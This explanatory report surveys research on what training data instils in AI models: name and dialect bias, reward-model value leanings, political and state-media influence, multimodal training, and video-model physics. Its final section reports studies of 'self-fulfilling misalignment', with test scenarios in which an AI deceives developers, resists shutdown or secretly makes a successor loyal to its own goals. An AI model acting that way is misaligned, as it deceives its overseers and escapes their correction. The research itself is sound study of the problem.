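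The names had small effects that mostly followed familiar stereotypes. Eighteen of the 19 models called people with Black names aggressive more often, by 1.2 percentage points on average, though the gap was statistically significant in only one. Seventeen rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, and 18 rated them as less confident. The exception was hiring, where all 19 models called people with Black or Arab names more hireable than people with white names, by 3 and 8 points on average. Human employers in comparable experiments have favoured white names.

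Dialect had a far larger effect. The models were 77 points less likely to call a text professional in tone when it was in African American English. That gap is weak evidence of bias, since many people use "professional" to mean standard English. But for the same content, the models were also 31 points less likely to call the writer hireable and 18 points less likely to call the writer intelligent, and these judgments are harder to defend as descriptions of style. Törnberg used few texts and made them by applying grammatical rules, so the exact numbers may not carry over to natural writing.

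Havinga gave six decision models 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa, and changed only the person's age, race and gender. Five of the models favoured women over men, by at most 1.5 percentage points. When the question was whether to harm one person to prevent a catastrophe, all six judged the harm more acceptable if the victim was a man. Neither result is what a history of discrimination against women would suggest. The results could come from an old protective attitude toward women in the training text, from post-training against sexism, or from both, and Havinga did not design the experiment to separate these causes.

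### What post-training removes, hides and adds

A model still has a bias if indirect tests can detect it. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the Implicit Association Test into an indirect test for language models. For example, a model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must assign a man's or a woman's name to each one. It scores 1 if it assigns Ben to every career word and Julia to every family word, 0 if it splits them evenly, and −1 if it fully reverses the stereotype. Models that had passed direct tests of fairness still showed clear stereotypes on this test.

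Apsel and Jones repeated the test in 2026 on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so part of that drop may have other causes. The Claude row is cleaner because it compares one model with its reasoning switched off and on. To check whether reasoning weakens all learned associations, the researchers also tested neutral words such as "cause" that tend to appear near negative or positive words, and they saw no similar reduction. The GPT and Claude models seem to have recognised social stereotypes as something to avoid and corrected for them when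 they could reason first, but their associations between words remained.

Törnberg suggests that developers correct the biases an auditor can easily see, which would explain why dialect bias outlasts name bias. Anyone can check whether Lakisha gets a lower score than Emily, but few people think to test a sentence that begins "He be working". In hiring, the correction seems to have gone past equality. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models wrote in the dialect, they still drew on stereotypes about how African Americans grow up, but in an unusually cheerful tone. A test that looks only for negative language would miss these stereotypes.

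Post-training can also add a bias. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models. Each model chose between pairs of applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied the name and graduation date on one of the profiles. Post-training made the models better at matching qualifications to the job. It also lowered the selection rate of older applicants by 3.6 points on average, with a decline in eight of the ten models. In Olmo 3, whose intermediate versions are public, the age bias came mainly from the stage in which the model imitates examples of good answers. That stage also improved the model's judgment of qualifications the most.

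### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model produces scores that steer another model's training. Developers usually make one by taking an existing language model and training it further on pairs of answers that people have ranked, so its scores may reflect more than those people's judgment. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated whether a reward model keeps the leanings of the language model it was made from.

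Researchers compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They used 54 variations on questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. For every prompt, each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The researchers then looked up how the models ranked words that psychologists had already sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

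The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the models were not just favouring certain words regardless of the question. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among their ten highest-ranked answers, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33. Both families therefore favoured communion words over agency words, and the Llama-based models preferred agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same human rankings, but the one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

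To find the origin of the difference, the team went back to the language models themselves. The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, before any post-training, already had the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words. Next, the researchers treated the gap between two language models as if it were a reward. If *p* is the probability that Gemma gives a word and *q* the probability that Llama gives it, the difference log *q* − log *p* is the reward that would push Gemma toward Llama's answer. The trouble is that rare words distort it. A word with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a difference of 6.9, though neither model would ever output it. A word that goes from 0.1 to 0.6 has a difference of only 1.8. The team therefore weighted the difference by the word's average probability:

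$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

On the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the two starting points, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 human rankings, the gap between the models narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Largely offsetting it took about 100,000 rankings or more. Even after 100,000, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models differed after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserves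 more of the original model.

An inherited preference can count twice. In the standard mathematics of this kind of training, the steered model's probability for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward *r*:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Suppose a base model gives "freedom" a probability of 0.6 and "love" 0.4, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If the reward model is built from the same base model and its scores favour "freedom" by another factor of 1.5, the ratio becomes 2.25 to 1, or 69% to 31%. This can happen even if the people who ranked the answers didn't prefer "freedom".

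The experiments used one-word answers, and the reward models the team trained were small. The experiments also don't show what in the two corpora produced the difference, and outsiders can't easily investigate this because Google and Meta don't publish their training data. Still, the result weakens the idea that human feedback replaces the values a model learned in pretraining.

### Politics, governments and languages

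Most large studies place chatbots somewhat left of centre. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the training data lean the same way, using language models to classify English documents sampled from six open datasets.

| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
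| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2 pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 examples of good answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning classifiers could have produced these figures, but a separate count based on the known leanings of news websites found a lean in the same direction. The team also measured positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, in both the datasets and the models. The two matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88. This suggests that the models may have picked up their positions from the data, but the evidence covers only eight issues. None of the datasets leaned right, so the comparison can't show how a model trained on right-leaning text would respond.

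A model's own political position is also hard to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 divisive American survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began with "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat. The rise was smaller partly because there was less room for it. When asked what an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. A standard audit may therefore measure a mix of the model's own position and its response to whoever it assumes is asking.

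The political bias a model shows also depends on the task. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models predict votes on real motions and found left-leaning or centrist positions. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had models write neutral summaries of political news, and found that Gemini's leaned right and GPT's slightly left.

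Governments can influence a corpus more directly than ordinary writers can. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a large open web dataset for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of them.

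To test for a causal effect, the same team gave Llama 2 13B, an older open model, extra pretraining on Chinese documents and compared its answers in Chinese with the original's. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, the new model's answer was more favourable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". The original had been trained on little Chinese text, so the extra documents probably changed its answers more than they would change a current model's.

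Commercial models show a related pattern across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders. The less free a country's press, the more favourably the models described its government in that language. This correlation may have other causes, but state media could plausibly influence models through their training data, especially in small languages. State media supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Censorship also removes opposing views from the data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law punishes dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the Russian web mostly carries the state's view of them. The TildeOpen team filtered its Russian data for this reason.

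Language also changes a model's answers on less controlled subjects. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write arguments for and against a position and then a neutral text, on 14 topics and in 16 languages. They measured where each neutral text fell on a line between the two sides. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral texts fell, and the choice of model for only 12%. But no language was consistently more conservative than another, and the pattern did not match known differences in cultural values. The wording of individual prompts caused far more variation than all the systematic factors together. All the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the translation.

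A model can describe a culture's values accurately without reflecting them in its own answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a study in which five GPT models gave survey answers typical of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests how well newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, describe the values of 40 countries. It reports that they locate the countries well but are unreliable on how values have changed. A system that learns from decades of text at once is likely to have this weakness.

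### Does human writing entrench prejudice or supply the case against it?

One can read this evidence as a warning that web data entrench the groups that already dominate. People with time, education and internet access write most of the text, and filters then discard text in dialects that look like poor English. *Dialect vs Demographics* adds that reward models are less accurate on texts in African American English and tend to score them lower, which penalises the dialect a second time. States can also flood the web with their own material and silence their critics. If a model then always chooses the likeliest answer, it gives only the majority's view. All of this can happen without any developer being bigoted, and a larger corpus from the same sources would not fix it.

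Training text also contains abolitionist speeches, feminist essays, court rulings against discrimination and decades of research on prejudice, and a model has to learn their arguments to predict them. Ceron and colleagues found that minority rights and gender equality were characteristic subjects of left-leaning documents, which were more numerous than right-leaning ones. Post-training can draw on this material, since a few thousand examples of fair answers could hardly teach a network what unfairness is from scratch. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT produced stereotyped word associations but immediately identified the bias when asked whether it could be wrong. Reasoning reduced Claude's stereotype score by about 69% without further training.

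Both readings describe the corpus correctly but disagree about which part of it governs behaviour. The evidence favours the pessimistic reading when a model answers quickly. Havinga's decision models reply without reasoning, and most of the stereotypes that Apsel and Jones measured appeared before the model had reflected. Gemini and Llama didn't improve even when they reasoned. Reasoning also did little to reduce stereotypes about skin tone and weight, perhaps because words like "dark" and "fat" have so many innocent uses that the models didn't notice the problem. A moral argument in the corpus helps only if the model recognises that it applies. Where a government's critics could not publish, the argument may be missing from text in that country's language.

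### Which biases would matter in a more capable system?

Small biases matter more when many decisions depend on similar systems. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer can try another, but this helps less if every employer's software has the same prejudice. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of their ten models usually preferred the rival. If the models had judged independently and each had rejected half of all applicants, about 1% would have been shut out. The base models shut out 5.6% and the post-trained ones 17.3%. Most of the increase came from better agreement about qualifications, which is not a bias. But the post-trained models shut out 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. A single AGI that screened applicants for most employers would remove even the variety that ten companies provide.

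Tailoring answers to each user's politics could also matter more at that scale. A system that guesses each user's views and leans toward them might please everyone while giving citizens incompatible accounts of the same policy. A system that answered differently in each language would have a similar effect between countries.

Greater ability should reduce biases that are mistakes of fact. A more capable model could check census data instead of assuming that women in a profession are younger than men, or notice that its information about a country is 20 years old. It could also judge a person's work directly and rely less on what is typical of a group. The hiring experiment only partly supports this expectation. Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models', but the share explained by race, gender and age stayed about the same,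 at 1.5% and 1.6%. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also cites work in which more advanced models sometimes showed more implicit bias but less explicit bias.

There is less reason to expect greater ability to change a model's values. Preferring freedom to love is not an error that a more capable model would notice, and the gap between Llama and Gemma grew with model size. Better prediction also would not help where the world is unfair. If a company has rarely promoted older workers, a system that forecasts promotions accurately will rank them low, and will do so more reliably as it improves. To prevent this, someone has to judge that the forecast is the wrong basis for the decision.

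## What do images, sound and video add?

Photographs, recordings and video preserve things that nobody put into words, such as the layout of a kitchen or the pause before an awkward answer. Leading models now train on all of these, and some researchers believe that text alone could never produce general intelligence.

### Turning pictures and sound into tokens

A language model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers. Developers add pictures by converting them into vectors too. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, describes a common method of cutting an image into small squares and turning each one into a vector that resembles the vector for a word.

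A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, for example, yields 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a square contains 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers, *x*, by a table of learned weights, *E*, and adds a vector *p* for the position of the square:

$$z_i = E x_i + p_i$$

Without the position vectors, the network would have no information about how the squares were arranged. Many systems first run the squares through a separate vision network and pass its output to the language model along with the text.

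For sound, developers usually cut a recording into slices lasting a few hundredths of a second and measure the strength of each pitch in every slice. Video requires the most computing. At two frames a second and 196 squares a frame, one minute of video takes 23,520 tokens, while the words spoken in that minute might take 200. Developers often skip frames or shrink them to save computing, which loses fast movements and small details.

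In the simplest joint training, the model receives a picture and predicts its caption. The loss is the same as for text, except that the picture comes first:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{next word} \mid \text{picture, preceding words})$$

Training on captioned images teaches a model to pick out what people mention. If captions read "coffee on a table" and rarely give the number of cups, learning to count the cups hardly lowers the loss. Models that generate pictures or video must learn more of the detail. In diffusion, a widely used method, a program adds random noise to an image and the network learns to remove it a little at a time.

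### What writing leaves out

Pitch and timing usually reveal whether someone who says "great job" is sincere, but the written words don't. Video can show where someone is pointing when they say "put it over there." It also records ordinary conduct that everyone knows but few people write down, such as how far apart strangers stand in a queue.

Predicting video should also teach a model about space. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, so a model that represents depth can predict the next frame better. LeCun worked on video prediction for at least ten years, hoping it would teach a system that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently.

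Cause and effect are harder to learn by watching. LeCun defines a world model as a system that takes the state of the world, *s*, and a possible action, *a*, and predicts the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Most online video shows how a scene changes but not the actions that cause the change. Dashcam video shows a car slowing down when a light turns red, but not the driver's foot on the brake. A model trained on such video could learn that red lights themselves slow cars, and would then wrongly predict that a car will slow down at a red light even if its driver has fallen asleep.

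### Could text alone be enough?

LeCun's best-known argument compares a chatbot's training text with what a small child sees. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* has a version from 2024, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports one from 2026.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
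| Time a person would need to read it | 170,000 years | 400,000 years |
| What a four-year-old has seen | 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's input divided by text | 50 | about 1 |

In the 2024 version, the text came to 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each. A four-year-old had been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carried about 20 million bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 20{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

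The 2026 total for the child implies a rate of under two million bytes a second, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. This lower rate and a larger estimate for the text together remove the child's fifty-fold advantage. LeCun now bases his argument on the kind of data rather than the amount, because video is repetitive but full of information about how objects behave.

Counting bytes is a weak way to compare text and video, because a second of film of an empty corridor can take up millions of bytes, while the sentence "the corridor was empty" takes 22. Fridman similarly objected that language is already compressed. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate account of what people perceive and imagine, and that picturing a water bottle turned 90 degrees has nothing to do with words.

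People blind from birth are a more serious problem for the argument, because they receive none of this visual data and become as intelligent as anyone else. But they can touch, hear and move, so their example doesn't show that words alone are enough for intelligence. LeCun claims more broadly that intelligence needs grounding, a connection between words and some reality outside language. He accepts that this reality could be a simulation.

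Children learn language from far fewer words than models. They hear fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the training data of modern language models at 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of language models as a tool for linguistics, accepts that the models' data are also less rich than a child's. If sight explained the child's efficiency, adding pictures should help a model trained on little text, but so far it hasn't. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) finds that small models trained on text and captioned images do worse on language tests than models trained on text alone. Differences in the language data seem to be a major cause, so the pictures themselves may not have hurt performance.

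LeCun said in 2024 that language models could reason and plan only in a very primitive way, if at all. Later results count against this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements that include a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The models behind such results may have trained on images too, but it is hard to see how photographs would have helped much with either. LeCun's other examples have held up better, since no robot can do the housework that a ten-year-old can. Whether text could be enough for an AGI therefore depends partly on the definition. A definition limited to intellectual work would include proving theorems and exclude clearing a table,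 but it would also include tasks that require looking, such as reading an X-ray or checking a building plan.

### Do text and image models agree about the world?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models grow, they converge on the same understanding of the world, whether they learn from text, images or other data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind the shadows that people see. If they are right, it would matter less whether developers trained a model on text or images.

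The evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model found the ten most similar images, and a language model that received only the captions found the ten most similar captions. A larger overlap between the two lists meant that the models represented the world more similarly. The lists overlapped more when the language model was stronger.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with far larger collections. With 1,024 images the overlap was 0.135, or slightly more than one item in ten. With 15 million it fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, so the greater difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the drop. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car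 in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

When Koepke and colleagues had each list contain the nearest 1% of items, so that it grew with the collection, the overlap stayed stable. The models therefore form similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Smaller tests with sound and video gave a similar pattern.

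Other studies give the hypothesis more support. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) finds that text and image models agree up to twice as much about pictures on which vision models agree with one another.

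The two kinds of model may broadly agree because both have learned how the world is organised, or because both have learned what people pay attention to, since the people who photograph dogs and weddings also write about them. Either way, a model trained only on text would capture roughly which things look alike, but would probably miss much of the detail in a photograph.

### What video models learn about physics

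An unpeeled orange floats in water because its peel contains air, but a peeled orange sinks. *SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten video models on 222 such pairs of experiments. Each model received an opening picture and a description that left out the result. Seedance 2.5, the best of the ten, showed both oranges floating.

Yang and colleagues counted a pair of videos as correct only if both were, because a model that always makes the orange float would get half of the individual videos right. Seedance got 53.8% of individual videos right but only 24.8% of pairs. When both videos in a pair had a clear result, every model showed the same result in both videos in more than half of cases. The models may be reproducing whichever outcome is more common in online video.

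One of the models, Cosmos3-Super, can answer in words as well as generate video. Its written answers predicted both results correctly for 63.1% of the pairs, but its videos were correct for only 9.0%. When the researchers added the correct results to the descriptions, the videos were still correct for only 27.5%. The model evidently knew more physics than its videos showed. Because it could express that knowledge in words, the finding counts somewhat against the idea that text is inferior to images and video.

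*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured positions, angles and timings in 1,280 videos from eight models. Seedance again did best, with 57.76 points out of 100. All the models scored at least 93 on connected vessels, where water settles at the same level on both sides. On free fall they averaged 26.61, although every video showed a recognisable falling object. The distance an object falls should grow with the square of the time, so that it falls four times as far in two seconds as in one, but the models usually got this wrong.

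No model earned any points for physics in the test where a floating piece of ice with a stone inside it melts. Suppose the stone weighs 30 grams and has a volume of 10 cubic centimetres. While the ice floats, it displaces an extra 30 cubic centimetres of water to support the stone's weight. Once the ice melts and the stone sinks, the stone displaces only 10, so the water level falls. Few people have filmed this, and working it out requires a principle rather than a familiar image.

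The scores are less precise than they look. In the test by Gao and colleagues, two people agreed on which of two videos was more physically correct only 56.6% of the time, and the automatic measurements agreed with a person 51.6% of the time. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 34.8% of the descriptions in an older test, which compares generated videos with real recordings, were unclear or wrong. After they corrected these and other faults, the leading model, Wan 2.2, dropped to third out of six. Rankings of video models are therefore unreliable, but differently designed tests show the same basic weakness.

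LeCun blames the training method. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a model that minimises its squared error in each pixel will predict a half-transparent ball on both sides. When a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting either 0 or 1 gives 0.5. Diffusion models avoid the blur by generating one possible future, but as the orange shows, a sharp picture can still be wrong.

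LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), doesn't predict pixels. One network, *f*, turns a video into an abstract description, and a second, *g*, uses a damaged version of the video to predict the description of the whole:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert g(f(x_{\text{damaged}})) - f(x_{\text{whole}}) \rVert^2$$

The description can leave out unpredictable details, such as the pattern of a carpet that hasn't come into view. But *f* could give every video the same description, which would make the loss zero and teach the system nothing, so developers need extra measures to prevent this. The Next Web reports that LeCun says video models from his new company, AMI, can spot impossible events. This is useful but easier than prediction, since a viewer can notice that a ball has vanished without knowing how fast it should have fallen.

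### Simple pictures, wrong answers

Models also make mistakes about pictures that they only have to describe. *Humanity's First Exam* contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam. Kelly and colleagues started with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so this figure describes known weak spots rather than everyday use. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 other questions that are easy for people, also finds consistent weaknesses in reading, counting and following moving objects.

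Reasoning before answering helped much less with pictures than with text, probably because reasoning can only use what the vision part of the system passes on. If the vectors for a picture of a mug don't record whether there is steam, the model can't recover this by thinking for longer.

### Whose homes, whose voices

Collections of images and recordings contain far more from some places and people than from others. In 2017 Shreya Shankar and colleagues found that about 45% of the images in ImageNet, which developers used to train many vision models, came from the United States. China and India, with over a third of the world's population, together supplied about 3%. In 2019 Terrance DeVries and colleagues tested commercial recognition systems on photographs of household objects from around the world. The systems were 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on objects from American homes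 than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. For example, they recognised liquid soap in a British bathroom but mistook bars of soap in Nepal for food.

Image generators can exaggerate stereotypes, just as text generators can. In 2023, Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg had Stable Diffusion draw people in various occupations. About 3% of the judges it drew were women, compared with 34% of actual American judges.

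Accent has a similar effect on speech recognition. Researchers measure this with the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found an average error rate of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. The gap remained when people from both groups said identical phrases, so pronunciation was responsible, not just vocabulary or grammar. These audits are several years old, and newer systems make fewer mistakes overall, so the gaps may now be smaller. Errors like these can also enter training data, because developers often train models on automatic transcripts of online video.

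Video is also biased because people mostly film what they think is worth watching. When Rädsch and colleagues had Wan 2.2 generate a video of a rubber duck sitting motionless on a table, a hand appeared and touched it. Another model, P-Video, zoomed in on a teapot although the prompt specified a still camera. Hardly anyone uploads videos in which nothing happens, so a model trained on online video might well predict an interruption. It may also predict louder quarrels, cleaner kitchens and smoother repairs than occur in life. The head-camera recordings that companies now buy from factory workers should correct some of this, although people who know they are wearing a camera may behave differently.

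### What a system trained on all four would still lack

A system that learned from text, images, sound and video would probably share most of people's everyday categories. It could learn what an embarrassed voice sounds like, how a crowd moves through a door and what usually happens when someone drops a glass. But it would know them mainly from the point of view of people who own cameras and have a reason to record.

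A model trained on images, sound and video would still have no sense of touch and no body that gets tired or hurt. A model can predict what people do when they are hungry without needing to eat, so it could describe a motive accurately without having it.

It would also lack experience of the consequences of its own actions. A child who wonders whether a cup will tip over can push it, and then has to deal with the spilled milk. A model in pretraining gets only the experiments that people chose to film. Robots and simulators can fill part of this gap by recording each action with its result, and reinforcement learning already gives models rewards for what they do. But a low reward for a failed task is not much like a burn or a lost friend. Researchers could measure how much acting adds to watching by training one system on its own experiments with floating and sinking objects and another on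 videos of the same experiments, then testing both on objects new to them.

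## Do writings about AI make AI behave as they describe?

A language model's corpus includes stories in which the computer HAL 9000 kills crew members on a spaceship, and researchers' explanations of how a future AI system might deceive its developers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that an AI assistant behaves worse because its corpus has led it to expect bad behaviour from AIs. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that developers and users would not want, such as deception or resisting shutdown.

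Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, hypothesized in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training on text in which AIs deceive people makes a model more deceptive, not just more knowledgeable about deception. Similarly, GPT-3 sometimes answered in German after training on descriptions of a German-speaking chatbot. Turner has called the effect "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

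A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, and it could work this out without reading a story about robots. To tell whether such behavior comes from this reasoning or from writings about AI, researchers need models that differ only in the writings about AI in their training data.

### Four models with different texts about AI

Tice and colleagues trained such models from scratch, at a cost of about $35,000 each. Every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The team trained one model on a normal corpus, a second on that corpus with nearly all text about AI removed, a third on the normal corpus plus documents about AIs that misbehave, and a fourth on the normal corpus plus documents about AIs that behave well. The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

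The filter was deliberately broad. It removed any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, including a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics. The team replaced the missing text by repeating other documents.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always has some advantage for the AI.

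For each of 2,671 questions, other AI models wrote thousands of news articles, lectures, film plots and other documents about AIs in similar situations. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect reached beyond the situations in the added text. The table gives the share of answers in which each model chose the misaligned action. In the last column, the models had been through post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

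| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal corpus | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on the normal corpus was close to indifferent. It also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position. Because the team asked every question in both orders, a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Part of the gap between the models trained on the normal and filtered corpora may therefore come from this position bias rather than from expectations about AI.

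Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, which is hard to explain if models simply copy how often each behavior appears in their training data. Suppose the normal corpus contained 100 documents about AIs in such situations, and the AI misbehaved in 45 of them. Adding 400 good documents would lower the rate to 45 out of 500, or 9%, as in the experiment. Adding 400 bad documents would raise it to 445 out of 500, or 89%, but the actual rate was 51%.

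The timing of the bad documents mattered more than their number. When the team added them only in the final billion tokens of training, the model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time on matched questions, even though it had seen only about a tenth as many bad documents.

After post-training, the model that had seen bad AIs throughout pretraining ended at 21%, well below the 34% of the model with the normal corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This fits earlier findings that some toxic text in a corpus can help developers make a model less toxic. But the models that had seen the bad documents only late in training ended at 42% and 43%, above the baseline. In an early version of the study, which the team posted in December 2025, a model that had seen the bad documents only in midtraining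 also ended above the baseline. The team trained one model for each condition, so chance may account for some of these differences.

Adding documents about good AIs is a form of alignment pretraining, in which developers choose pretraining text partly for its effect on a model's behavior. It lowered the models' scores on seven standard tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. It also did not prevent emergent misalignment. All four models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

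Given the same questions and instruction, the 7-billion-weight versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. Those models had more pretraining and different post-training, so developers can apparently reach scores similar to the 9% on this test by other means.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, tests whether the effect extends to long tasks. The team made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, another on the same amount about bad AIs, and the third on neither.

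All three versions then went through the same post-training, first on examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

On the original two-option questions, the version with good AIs did best and the one with bad AIs did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three versions behaved much better overall.

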